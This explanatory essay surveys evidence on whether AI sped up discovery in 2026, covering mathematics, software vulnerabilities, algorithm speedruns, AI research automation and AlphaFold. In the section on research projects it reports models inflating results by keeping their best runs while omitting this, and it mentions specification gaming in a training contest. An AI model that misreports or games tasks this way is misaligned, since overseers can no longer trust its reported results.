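The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and readers may worry that a step is wrong or that the code proves something other than the Riemann hypothesis. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers checked for both problems. They used two independent tools to compare Alpöge's theorem with the statement of the hypothesis that experts had already vetted in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. They also ran the proof through several checkers written in different programming languages, including two whose developers had proved that the checkers cannot accept a false proof. One checker took less than 28 minutes, according to Sutherland's *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The communities declared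 the proof correct the day after its release.

Nobody has yet read it in the ordinary sense. Alpöge tried to produce a version for people, but it passed 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*).

### How big was the jump?

*Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) provides the most useful measurement. It ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the 100 most-mentioned problems, 32 were resolved in the six months before early December 2026. That is more than were resolved from 1992 to 2025, when the highest total in any single year was four.

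Those six months therefore contained more than 34 years of progress at the average rate since 1992. On this measure, mathematics has had a much clearer discontinuity than chess, where AI Impacts found no jump of even ten years. But mentions show how much attention a problem gets, which is only a rough guide to its importance. And if the ranking adds up mentions over many years, a problem solved in 1995 had less time to collect them, which would make the earlier record look poorer than it was. Neither flaw seems large enough to explain a rate 16 times that of the best previous year.

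djbinder also tested a common suspicion, that AI is mainly good at finding counterexamples. Patel accepted this in mid-November, and the headlines of the summer encouraged it. But among the top 300 problems, counterexamples made up a fifth of AI's results and a quarter of people's results over the previous decade. Leech and colleagues found much the same share, 78 out of 372, in OpenAI's October release.

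Discoveries can jump even when AI's ability grows steadily. Suppose the difficulty of famous open problems is spread evenly from 100 to 130 on some scale, and AI starts at 40 and gains 20 points a year. For three years it solves none of them, and in the fourth it solves two thirds. Patel's account of the past few years fits this fairly well. He recalls that models could not reliably add four-digit numbers in 2023, could barely do school competition problems in 2024 and won Olympiad gold in 2025. Jones's Hex programs had to pass a similar threshold.

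This jump may also be temporary. Terence Tao, a mathematician at UCLA, warned in September that good open problems are a non-renewable resource that people are using up. Anyone can invent a new question, such as the value of some very distant digit of π, but hardly any such question teaches mathematicians anything. Tao (2026) compares this to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by an ocean. If he is right, progress may slow again after this burst, as in Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model. At most 68 of djbinder's 100 problems are still unsolved.

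Competition makes the shortage worse. In a passage that Willison reproduced, Tao observed that even a rumour that somebody is working on a problem now sets off a huge AI effort to solve it first. Mathematicians therefore have a reason to keep promising ideas to themselves. The field could lose discoveries as a result, and a count of solved problems would not show that loss.

### A day's work for three dollars

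The evidence from theoretical physics fits the extra-worker picture better. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra et al., 2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished research calculations, each with a definite answer. The model got 49 right, at an average cost of under $3. Graders had at first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

A world expert would need about a day or less for a typical problem in the set. The model did what experts can already do, at a tiny fraction of the price, and made fewer errors than some of the people who wrote the answer key. Physicists still had to decide which calculations were worth doing. Saving a day hardly matters to a project that consists of one such calculation followed by a year of waiting for a telescope, but a theorist who does one calculation after another could get much more done.

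### How much is this like AlphaZero?

AI's progress in mathematics resembles AlphaZero's in games in some ways. Lean checks a proof as exactly as the rules of Go determine a winner, even if no person could follow the proof. In both cases the change came faster than most specialists expected, and experts found some of the results astonishing. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of responses to the October release, Tim Santens wrote that he had thought one of the theorems, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, was "complete science fiction".

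But unlike AlphaZero, which never saw a human game, the language models that did this mathematics had learned from mathematicians' writing, and it shows in their proofs. Roman Sauer, another contributor to the collection, has a favourite trick that replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory, the study of how systems behave on average over time. He found the trick, and two papers that use it, in OpenAI's solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". He called the solutions deeply creative and said he was stunned.

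Sauer's example lies somewhere between the two pictures. People had already developed the tool, and a mathematician who knew both Sauer's papers and the other field might have made the connection. Nobody had, and an AI that has read widely in every field is well placed to make it. This is more than an ordinary extra worker could offer, though it is still a search through existing human work.

The length of the Riemann proof is weaker evidence of a jump than it looks. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, thinks its 17 million lines are probably more Lean than people have ever written. At 1,000 lines a day, one person would need about 47 years to type it, but 100 people would need less than six months. Whether a large enough group of people would have found the idea matters more. Alessandro Maria Masullo, working without AI, had already shown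 colleagues a draft proof of more than 900 pages. He says it is far from ready and has problems. If he or somebody else repairs it, a single person will turn out to have been close to proving the theorem without AI.

The unreported failures matter less for this question than for others, because they don't make a correct proof any less correct. But they do show that AI's ability is uneven. The October model solved or partly solved only about 9 per cent of the problems it tried, whereas AlphaZero could play any chess position well. When a company publishes only its successes, it is also hard to tell whether AI solved the problems that matter or those that happened to suit it. The Riemann hypothesis is the best answer to that doubt because people had been naming it for decades as the result to watch for, as Yudkowsky pointed out in a post that Mowshowitz quotes.

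Solving given problems is also only part of mathematics. Ord wrote this autumn that there is very little evidence that AI can ask powerful questions or find "profound new fields of mathematical enquiry". Collas (2026), in *Fundamental Mathematics in the Age of AI*, goes further and calls theorems and proofs the residue of work whose real product is human understanding. On that view, a quarter of a million unreadable pages add little, at least until someone finds a shorter argument that people can follow.

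Ord's point still holds for the choice of questions, because people posed every problem in this section. It may not hold for new ideas much longer. In March 2026 Tao told Patel that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis because a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant areas. If he was right, the proof contains one or the other. Alpöge's account suggests a new connection between Stepanov's method and theta lifts. Williams says the proof is too long and rough for anyone to know yet how much of it will be useful elsewhere.

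The jump has not reached the economy either. In *The Mathocalypse* (2026), Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist at the University of Texas at Austin, writes that he knows of no direct practical use for any of the October results. One of them speeds up the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies and is among the most widely used algorithms. The improvement lowers an exponent from 1 to 0.9999999999999, which would save less than one step in a trillion for a billion data points. Aaronson still thinks it is a mistake to dwell on this, and he has no doubt that people who understood the ideas in all 372 papers could do useful things with some of them.

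### Forecasts that events overtook

Mathematicians' assessments of AI have quickly become outdated. In the March interview, Tao thought AI was making papers richer and broader but not deeper, and he expected teams of people and AI to dominate mathematics for much longer. That prediction has partly held up. Such a team proved the Riemann hypothesis, but according to Anthropic, Claude found the core of the 3-SAT algorithm alone.

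On 12 August, Howlett reported in *Scientific American* that Claude had made significant progress on a problem related to the Riemann hypothesis, under the headline "No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem". The report was accurate, but an AI-assisted proof of the hypothesis arrived within 100 days. Tao had guessed that such a proof might come in 2050. In July, forecasters on Metaculus still expected one in the 2040s, and just before it arrived they expected it in 2035. Mowshowitz suspects that some of them had not updated their forecasts. But Williams cites a group of forecasters with strong track records who also gave only a 10 per cent chance that another Millennium problem would be solved by the end of the year.

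All these forecasts erred in the same direction. That's a reason to distrust confident claims about what AI can't do in mathematics, including the claim that it will never produce a valuable theory. It's weaker evidence about fields where answers can't be checked quickly.

### Will AI research go the same way?

Patel thinks it will. Early in 2026 he would have said superintelligence was most of a decade away. On 13 November, a week before the Riemann proof, he wrote that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. AI's rapid progress in mathematics was a large part of the reason.

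He argues that Ord's objection supports the opposite conclusion. AI solved a Millennium problem without, as far as anyone can tell, being able to ask deep questions, so a lot of progress must be possible without such questions. AI research also needs them less than mathematics does. Mathematicians care about the number of unit distances among n points mainly because the question might lead to a new theory, whereas an AI company cares whether a training method works and will use one that nobody understands. Working through thousands of well-defined questions is therefore worth more in AI research than in mathematics.

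Patel's example is the transformer. Researchers knew about attention, a way for a model to weigh which other words matter to the one it is processing, several years before the transformer was published in 2017. Sholto Douglas, an AI researcher and a friend of Patel's, thinks someone could have combined the existing ideas two years sooner. If AI research is full of discoveries like that, a persistent system that knows all the neighbouring fields should find them quickly. People would have made these discoveries anyway, so Patel's forecast of superintelligence relies on something quite close to the extra-worker picture.

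There are good reasons to doubt that the parallel will hold, and the most obvious is the cost of checking ideas. Suppose one idea in 100 works. If each attempt costs $1,000, as a proof might, finding the good one costs about $100,000. If each attempt needs a $1 million training run, finding it costs about $100 million. A small improvement may also be hard to tell from luck, which never happens with a proof. The difference shrinks if small experiments predict large ones, but Whitfill and Wu could not tell from their data whether they do.

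Mathematics also had an unusual stock of problems ready for AI. People had spent a century or more stating them precisely and arguing about which ones mattered, and for most of that time only a few specialists worked on each. In AI research, by contrast, companies already pay thousands of skilled people to look for better training methods, so AI may find fewer improvements that people have missed. The transformer looks easy in hindsight because we now know which pieces to combine. A researcher in 2015 had many other combinations to choose from and would have had to pay to test them.

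Williams raises the broader possibility that the intelligence needed to prove theorems may not extend far beyond mathematics and code. AI could then solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. Patel could reply that AI research is mostly mathematics and code. But that research also involves deciding what a model should be good at, which a proof checker can't evaluate.

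## Has discovery sped up in software, algorithms and AI research?

Software and algorithms are the most favourable fields for AI after mathematics, because a computer can often test a program in seconds. If AI speeds up discovery wherever answers are quick to check, it should do so in these fields too.

In August 2026 Tom Cunningham and Nate Rush of METR looked for a speed-up in public records of discoveries. They plotted every series they could find and checked whether its slope changed around January 2026, when they thought AI's effects might begin to show. They counted all discoveries, including those by people who worked faster with AI's help but didn't mention it. However, this method can't show what caused a change.

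### A flood of vulnerabilities

The clearest change was in software vulnerabilities, flaws that an attacker could exploit.

| Software | Reports in 2025 | Reports in 2026 | Yearly rate compared with 2025 | Reports in 2026 that credit AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| cURL, which transfers data over the internet | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 8 times | 15 |
| OpenSSL, which encrypts connections | 6 | 39 by 5 August | 11 times | 18, and possibly 9 more |
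| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 2.8 times | 37 |
| Microsoft products | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 2.5 times | 26 |

Trivial bugs alone could produce the same counts, but in cURL, reports above the lowest severity rose from two in all of 2025 to 14 in less than half of 2026. Most of the reports that credit AI were minor, and across all of METR's data the serious categories grew less than the rest. Attacks have grown even more slowly. In the first half of 2026, attackers were known to have exploited 10 per cent more vulnerabilities than in the previous six months, while the number of known vulnerabilities was 45 per cent higher. That gap could narrow, because attackers may take months to exploit a flaw.

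Finding a flaw doesn't make software safer until someone fixes it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Mythos Preview model found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within weeks, and that defenders now struggle more to fix flaws than to find them.

All this looks like a large increase in the number of competent bug hunters. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked Mythos Preview to find a way into a program overnight, and had a working attack by the morning. The model did an expert's job instead of helping an expert work faster. Human specialists already knew how to look for such flaws, and enough of them could probably have found many of the same ones.

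### Seven series with no clear change

Cunningham and Rush also followed seven measures of how good algorithms have become. None shows a comparable change.

| Series | What it measures | Recent progress | AI's part |
|---|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT | Time to train a small language model to a fixed quality | Little in early 2025, regular since September 2025 | Five records |
| CIFAR-10 | Time to train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy | Latest recognised record is 23 per cent faster | Set the latest record |
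| Hutter Prize | Size of a compressed file of Wikipedia text | No new record since October 2023 | None |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial program for planning problems | Gains of 13, 9, 13 and 1 per cent in 2022–2025 | None credited |
| MIPLIB | Best known answers to a public set of planning problems | Largest waves in 2019 and 2020 | None stated |
| Stockfish | Chess strength on fixed hardware | About 50 Elo a year since 2013 | One small speed improvement |
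| Matrix multiplication | How fast the work grows as the matrices get bigger | Exponent fell from 2.3737 to 2.3713 between 2010 and 2024 | None |

Stockfish is the most informative of these. Testers play every development version 20,000 times against the same opponent on the same machine, so faster hardware can't contribute to the measured gains. At 50 Elo a year, Stockfish should have gained about 30 points between January and mid-August 2026. If AI had doubled the pace, Stockfish would have gained about 60, and 20,000 games should easily reveal the difference.

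Some of the other series could not have shown an acceleration. Gurobi's developers release one version a year, and the figures stop at 2025. Mathematicians improved the exponent for matrix multiplication six times between 2010 and 2024. If AI had doubled that rate in January, there would still have been about a 60 per cent chance of no improvement by mid-August. The case against an acceleration therefore rests mainly on Stockfish, MIPLIB and the two training contests.

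Cunningham and Rush find the result puzzling. In January, TTT-Discover had reported advances on every optimisation problem it tried, at very little cost, so one might have expected others to make similar advances across the field.

### Why some fields and not others?

Cunningham and Rush suggest four explanations. People may have spent much more on AI in some fields. AI may be better at some kinds of problem, either because of the problems themselves or because companies trained it more heavily on them. Companies may keep some discoveries secret. Finally, some records are patchier than others, and gaps tend to hide an acceleration.

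Spending probably explains much of the difference. Anthropic pledged up to $100 million worth of Mythos Preview use to find and fix vulnerabilities, and an open-source chess program is unlikely to attract that much money.

Secrecy is a plausible explanation for the training contests. OpenAI says GPT-5.6 Sol ran a training process that made text generation over 15 per cent more efficient, and companies don't have to publish the details of such gains. Anthropic has also limited how much its Fable 5 model will help outsiders develop frontier language models. Secrecy is a poor explanation for chess, though, because an AI company has no obvious reason to hide a better version of Stockfish.

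The study used only public data, which AI agents gathered and analysed. Cunningham and Rush checked the agents' work but expect some mistakes remain. Their data end in mid-August, when the Poincaré conjecture was the only Millennium problem that had been solved. Two more were solved by the end of November. As of 16 November, METR's *Notes*, the group's list of informal research updates, contained no follow-up to the study.

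The autumn's results in mathematics fit the spending explanation, since OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems before the October release. A series may be flat because nobody has yet made a comparable effort.

### Picking the apples within reach

Cunningham and Shetty's apple-picking model offers another answer to the puzzle. Suppose a tree has 100 apples, each representing an improvement to a program. A person picks one a day from anywhere on the tree. An AI agent picks ten a day but can reach only the lowest 20.

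After one day the agent has ten apples and the person has one. After two days the agent has all 20 apples it can reach. The person catches up on the twentieth day and then moves ahead. So the agent is much better than a person for a short job but much worse for a long one.

A second agent of the same kind would halve the time to pick the 20 apples, but the two together couldn't pick any more than that. If people had already picked half the tree, about ten apples would be left within the agent's reach. If a similar agent had already picked all it could, none would be left. A new generation that could reach the lowest 35 would quickly pick another 15 and then stop.

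A company should therefore use agents first and pay people for what remains. The model stops applying once agents can make every discovery, because the company then has no reason to go back to human researchers.

This model explains how TTT-Discover could set records on several problems while the long-run trends stayed flat. It combines features of both pictures of AI research. Each generation of agents brings a jump that more agents of the previous generation could not have produced, but people could eventually have made the same discoveries.

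### The nanoGPT contest

METR tested the model on nanoGPT, a contest to train a small language model to a fixed quality as quickly as possible on eight chips. Since May 2024, contestants have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two. To compare AI with people, METR (2026) first estimated what an improvement costs in human labour. Two leading contestants said six of their records had together taken about 140 hours of work and cut the time by 9.8 per cent. METR settled on roughly 16 hours for each 1 per cent improvement, or about $2,500 at $150 an hour.

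METR then ran AI agents for up to five days each, with budgets of up to $10,000 for the models and their experiments. Claude Opus 4.8 achieved a real improvement of about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent. At METR's estimated rate, $10,000 of human labour would have bought an improvement of about 4 per cent. The apparent gains from the older GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 disappeared when METR repeated the measurements.

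METR defines an agent's expenditure horizon as the budget at which the agent and people do equally well. It was about $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. As the apple-picking model predicts, the agents were competitive on small budgets and fell behind on larger ones. The dollar figures are much less certain than this pattern. If a 1 per cent improvement costs people $10,000, Opus's horizon rises to $14,400, and if it costs $1,000, the horizon falls to $120. The agents started from code that already included some improvements made by AI, so earlier systems may have made some of the improvements these agents could have found.

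The contest's maintainer thought that about 60 per cent of Opus's gain and half of GPT-5.5's came from changes worth keeping. One of these, a better way to load data, was the kind of improvement people often contribute. But most of the agents' work was "fiddling with knobs", which the maintainer expected to be less useful for other models.

Human contestants needed about as much work to find each 1 per cent improvement when training lasted a minute and a half as when it lasted three minutes. In the idea production function, this means β is close to zero, so ideas hardly get harder to find. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range, and its estimates of the hours people worked are rough.

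In April, METR (2026) sorted the contest's first 77 records by how original they were. Four were credited to an AI system together with a person, and all four adapted or applied known techniques. One of the AI systems noticed that the program had been ignoring a setting, which people had missed for months. The absence of deep ideas in these four records fits the apple-picking model, but a few recent human records chosen at random would have looked much the same.

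Shallow and moderately original changes together made training 21 times faster, and deeper ones made it only about 1.5 times faster again. An AI that could find only ordinary improvements might still greatly speed up a neglected field.

Newer models do seem to get further. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (May 2026) described a version of the contest that counts training steps instead of time. After about 10,000 runs, AI agents had reached 2,930 steps, beating the human result of 2,990. In a later Prime Intellect comparison, the human record was 2,600 steps. Starting from 3,290, Opus 4.8 closed 39 per cent of the gap to that record, Opus 5 closed 54 per cent and Fable 5 closed 82 per cent.

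On these figures, agents took the lead, people overtook them, and newer agents then narrowed the gap. This roughly matches the apple-picking model's prediction, although people may have used AI to set the human record.

The blog post *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming* describes something similar in the CIFAR-10 contest, where Fable 5 found gains that the previous generation of models could not. METR notes that the contest had not recognised the new time by August and that there were concerns about Fable exploiting loopholes in the task.

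### Can AI do a whole research project?

A speed contest comes with a goal and a way to score results, but a researcher usually has to decide what to try, what would count as evidence and when to give up. Two tests in 2026 left more of these decisions to AI.

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment by Epoch AI. GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 each had 3,000 hours of computing on AI chips, without internet access, to invent a better way to train a language model after its initial training. Epoch compared the results with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recent method developed by humans in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither AI had seen the paper that introduced SDPO.

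By a generous measure, Sol's method achieved 35 per cent of SDPO's gain. But it also slowed training, and after Epoch allowed for this, the figure fell to 15 per cent. Even that gain seems to have come from copying older methods. Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

Both models overstated their results by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the best scores, even though they had written in their notes that this would inflate the results. If a useless method's score varies by about one point from run to run, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points above the average by luck alone. Fable mentioned the repeated runs only briefly and Sol did not mention them, so a person would have to check everything either model claimed.

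GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1 also failed to fully match the SDPO paper's results, even though both had probably seen the paper in training. Astra came closest by partly rebuilding SDPO from memory. Fable 5.1 tried to use the method but gave up after several failed experiments.

Epoch's comparison is demanding because SDPO is a human idea that worked, and most human ideas don't. The experiment doesn't show how often a human team with the same budget would have matched SDPO, and it covers only one discovery.

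In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents running Opus 4.8 the questions from two unpublished papers. Each agent had six days, $3,000 for the AI model and further money for experiments. The original authors graded the agents' papers as they would a conference submission, and gave them scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help and proposed research directions close to the authors' own. But they tested these ideas on small or artificial datasets, then treated weak negative results as important findings. Both gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and spent less than half of their budget for the AI model. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the authors later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats to the paper instead of changing the research.

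Kirgis and colleagues repeated one project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software, and it failed in much the same way. Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written the work and may have preferred their own approach. But grader bias wouldn't explain why an agent abandoned its best ideas with time and money left.

AI does much better when researchers give it a clear score. Anthropic asked AI agents to find ways for a weaker model to supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the worst and best possible results in about a week. The agents closed 97 per cent, using 800 hours of combined work and about $18,000 of computing. The agents designed every experiment, but people had chosen the problem and the scoring, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

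Anthropic also tested AI's research judgement and found that it often improved on a researcher's poor decisions but rarely on good ones. For 129 moments when a human researcher had gone off course, Anthropic asked Mythos Preview for the next step. A separate model, which could see how the work had turned out, rated Mythos Preview's choice above the researcher's 64 per cent of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had already chosen well, AI suggestions were rated better only about 20 per cent of the time.

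Such judgement is hard to practise because finding out whether a choice was good may take months. If a lack of it is holding these agents back, running more copies will help little.

### More code, faster researchers

Companies' own figures suggest a bigger change than these tests do. Anthropic reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code added to the company's main codebase, up from a few per cent before February 2025. Its typical engineer added eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, though Anthropic says this increase almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

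In March, 130 of Anthropic's research staff estimated how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without AI. The median answer was about four times as much, though Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. On one straightforward reading in Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, such a claim means that losing AI would be as bad for the company as having each technical employee work only one hour for every four they work now. In a wider METR (2026) survey, people thought AI had doubled the value of their work by March 2026, and METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group.

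In July Thomas Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, tried to estimate the gain from the amount of code instead. Suppose researchers spend half their time coding, AI doesn't help with anything else, and output is a Cobb-Douglas combination of code and other work. Then

researcher speed-up = (increase in code)^(share of time spent coding) = 8^½ = 2.83.

Kwa shows that the overall speed-up hardly depends on how well code can replace other work. If the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, researchers respond to faster coding by spending less time on it and much more on everything else. AI must then make coding about 23 times faster for the amount of code to rise eightfold, and the overall speed-up is 2.75. If the elasticity is 2, researchers spend most of their time coding, so AI needs to make coding only 4.8 times faster for the same rise in code, and the overall speed-up is 2.91.

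The quality of the code matters more. AI may use more lines for the same job, and people may ask it for tools they would never have bothered to write. They may also spend more time on code because AI makes it fun. Kwa's central estimate, which allows for some of this, is about 2.5. Nate Rush objected that AI code might be 1.5 times as long as human code and that about half of it might have very little value. The amount of useful code would then have risen only about 2.5-fold, and Kwa's formula would give a speed-up of about 1.6.

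In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed ways to track research as well as code. The Chinese technology site IT之家 describes the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026). Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its July internal records and grouped them by type. Claude investigated how much of each type AI was doing, and a separate Claude model rated each type on a scale from no AI involvement to full autonomy. By August, Claude led 26 per cent of the work, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Leading means that AI does most of a task from a broad instruction while a person supervises. Claude did none of the work with full autonomy.

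That is a very fast rise, although one Claude model was grading the work of others. The implied gain is also smaller than it might seem. If AI did 26 per cent of the work without taking up any human time, and people moved to the rest, each project would take 74 per cent as much human time and the same staff could finish 35 per cent more projects. Anthropic's staff also use AI in most of the work they still lead, so the total gain should be larger.

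### From faster researchers to more discoveries

Even a faster researcher doesn't speed up a company's research by the same amount, because experiments also need compute. Kwa uses a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

research speed-up = (researcher speed-up)^0.55 × (increase in compute)^0.45.

If researchers work 2.5 times as fast but get no extra compute, research progresses about 1.7 times as fast. They would have to work about 3.5 times as fast to double the pace of research. This is consistent with Anthropic's statement in April that AI was still "well short" of doubling its overall rate of progress.

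| Measure at Anthropic | Increase |
|---|---|
| Code per engineer, second quarter of 2026 | 8 times |
| Staff's estimate of their own output, March 2026 | 4 times |
| Kwa's central estimate of researcher speed | 2.5 times |
| Overall research speed by Greenblatt's rule | 1.7 times |

Kwa says computing power is tripling every year, which by the same rule makes research about 1.6 times as fast each year. On these rough figures, coding agents had sped up Anthropic's research by mid-2026 about as much as one year's growth in its computing power would.

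This helps to reconcile Anthropic's figures with METR's flat series. If AI made research 1.7 times as fast everywhere, the speedup might easily not show up in a seven-month record with few entries, whereas nobody could overlook an eightfold rise in cURL reports. A 1.7-fold speedup probably would have shown up in Stockfish's progress, but chess programmers don't have Anthropic's budget for AI.

Anthropic also loses part of the gain to internal bottlenecks. Its engineers now produce code faster than people can review it, and its staff have far more ideas than they can pursue. This is the weak-link problem from the growth models, within one company. According to The Decoder, OpenAI has reported that its researchers' output of tokens, the units of text a model processes, more than doubled with GPT-5.6, but token output is an even weaker measure of discovery than code output.

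Anthropic argues that AI can greatly speed up AI research without brilliant ideas, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. The nanoGPT records largely support this, since most of the speedup came from ordinary changes. The main exception is Muon, a new method for adjusting a network's weights, which people invented during the contest in 2024. It cut training time by about a fifth, and developers now use it to train some of the largest open models. No AI contribution to nanoGPT has had a comparable effect.

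## What has AI changed in laboratory science?

Many laboratory experiments take weeks or months, however quickly the researchers think. AlphaFold is the best candidate for a sudden advance in an experimental science, because its predictions of protein shapes can sometimes replace experiments. DeepMind released AlphaFold 2 in 2021, so researchers have had time to measure its effects.

### The protein-folding problem

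A protein is a chain of smaller molecules, called amino acids, that folds into a three-dimensional shape. This shape largely determines what the protein does and which drugs can attach to it. The order of the amino acids, called the sequence, is cheap to find because DNA encodes it directly, but finding the shape costs around $100,000 or more and takes months to years, according to Hill and Stein (2026) in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*. Since the 1970s scientists have worked out the shapes of about 130,000 different proteins, less than 0.1 per cent of those whose sequences they know.

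The protein-folding problem is to predict a protein's shape from its amino acid sequence. Nobody could do this by checking every possible shape. A small protein of 100 amino acids has about 10^47 of them, and a computer that checked ten trillion a second would need far longer than the age of the universe.

Fortunately the landscape is regular, and evolution provides clues to its pattern. If two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other. A program can therefore compare related proteins from many species to work out which parts of the chain lie close together. AlphaFold learned to use such clues by training on the Protein Data Bank, a public archive of structures found by experiment. Unlike AlphaZero, it depended on roughly $10 billion worth of other people's laboratory work.

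### From 40 points to 90

Every two years since 1994, researchers have used a blind contest called CASP to test how well programs predict protein shapes that experimenters have solved but not yet published. The main score, out of 100, is roughly the share of amino acids that a program places close enough to their true positions. The contest's assessors treat a score of 90 as being as accurate as an experimental result.

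Up to 2016, the winners' average score in the protein-structure prediction contest rarely passed 40. The first AlphaFold scored nearly 60 in 2018, and AlphaFold 2 scored nearly 90 in 2020. Even if the winners of 1994 had scored zero, scores would have risen by less than two points a year up to 2016. At that rate, the gain made between 2016 and 2020 would have taken more than 25 years. This estimate is rough because the proteins differ from one contest to the next, but the jump is much clearer than the one AlphaZero made in chess.

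In July 2021 DeepMind put 365,000 protein structures predicted by AlphaFold online, and a year later it expanded the collection to more than 200 million. If each had taken one scientist six months in a laboratory, the whole set would have needed 100 million researcher-years, which no realistic workforce could supply. But people could have worked out many of those structures one at a time, so AlphaFold's advantage over them is mostly scale.

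AlphaFold's predictions also aren't quite as good as experiments. Hill and Stein cite a comparison of about 100 structures in which roughly 10 per cent of the amino acids that AlphaFold had placed "very confidently" were meaningfully out of position. AlphaFold usually predicts a protein's default shape, but a drug designer may need the shape the protein takes when a particular molecule is attached.

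### What other scientists did with it

The Innovation Growth Lab, which advises governments on innovation policy, has studied AlphaFold 2's wider effects. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson (2025), in *AI in Science: Emerging evidence from AlphaFold 2*, traced citations from the three main AlphaFold 2 papers through about 5 million publications, patents, clinical articles and protein structures. They compared work that built on AlphaFold with ordinary structural biology, then made the same comparison for other AI methods of predicting structures, for prediction methods without AI, and for other recent advances in the field. These comparisons help separate AlphaFold's effect from the general advantage of working with something new.

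| Outcome | Difference for work that builds on AlphaFold 2 | Compared with other recent advances |
|---|---|---|
| New structures found by experiment | 45–49% more | Larger |
| Papers published | 2.5% more per researcher, 5.1% more per laboratory | Similar |
| Citations per paper | 29% more | Similar |
| Chance that a patent cites the work | 23–34% higher | Similar |
| Chance that a clinical article cites the work | About double for papers, no clear difference for researchers or laboratories | Larger for papers |

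AlphaFold's users did more experiments rather than replacing them with predictions. Hill and Stein found a likely reason in X-ray crystallography, the most common method of determining a protein's shape. Researchers grow crystals of the protein, record the pattern that X-rays make as they pass through, and work backwards to the shape. The last step is much easier if they can start from the known shape of a similar protein. Before AlphaFold, researchers could take this shortcut for just under half of the structures with no known relative. The share then rose by 21 percentage points, because they could start from a prediction.

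However, Hill and Stein found that researchers added new experimental structures to the Protein Data Bank at about the same rate before and after AlphaFold's release, based on deposits from 2017 to early 2024. This is compatible with a large gain among AlphaFold's users. If a tenth of laboratories used it and each found 45 per cent more structures, the total would rise by only 4.5 per cent, which is easy to miss in noisy data. The laboratories that adopted AlphaFold may also have been expanding already. Ampudia Vicente and Richardson matched researchers by their earlier careers but could not rule this out. They also counted a citation as a sign of use, which probably overstates how much people relied on the program. Google DeepMind supported their study, though the Innovation Growth Lab kept control of its methods and conclusions.

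The evidence for an effect on basic biology is stronger. Hill and Stein used a database of about 570,000 biologically important proteins, of which only 8 per cent had an experimental structure before AlphaFold. Biologists learned far more from predictions for the other 92 per cent than from predictions for proteins whose structures were already known. After the release, the number of papers on proteins without a known structure rose by 16 to 25 per cent relative to papers on the rest, and by 35 to 40 per cent in 2024. Some of this increase may be research that shifted between the two groups, so it doesn't mean that biology as a whole sped up by that much.

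The biochemist Andrea Pauli's laboratory, for example, knew that a protein called Bouncer on zebrafish eggs was essential for fertilisation, but not how it recognised sperm. AlphaFold predicted the structure of Tmem81, a protein whose role in reproduction was unknown. Her team then guessed that Tmem81 joins two other sperm proteins in a complex that recognises Bouncer, and confirmed this by experiment.

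### Why the gain shrank on the way to medicine

Hill and Stein found no such increase in early drug research. In the three years after AlphaFold's release, published tests of whether small molecules bind to a protein did not shift towards proteins whose structures were previously unsolved. The estimate is imprecise, and drug companies keep many of their tests secret, but any large shift in academic work should have shown up.

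A protein's shape is only one of the things a drug developer needs to know. Biologists first have to show that the protein matters in a disease. Chemists then look for molecules that bind to it, a step where knowing the shape helps a lot, and the best ones are tested in animals and finally in people. Researchers had shown that HIV could not reproduce properly without an enzyme called protease before they found the enzyme's shape in 1989. Regulators approved the first drug that blocks it in 1995, unusually quickly because of the AIDS emergency. For most of the proteins whose shapes AlphaFold added, nobody has yet shown that the protein matters in a disease.

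If a drug takes 12 years to develop and finding the protein's shape takes one of them, an instant prediction makes development only 9 per cent faster, because the other steps still take 11 years. This calculation leaves out drugs that nobody would have attempted without a predicted shape, which could be AlphaFold's largest contribution. As many as 4,500 human proteins may be suitable drug targets, and approved drugs act on only about 15 per cent of them. Papers linking proteins with previously unsolved shapes to disease have become much more common since 2023, so some of those new drugs may be coming.

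### AI-designed drugs in trials

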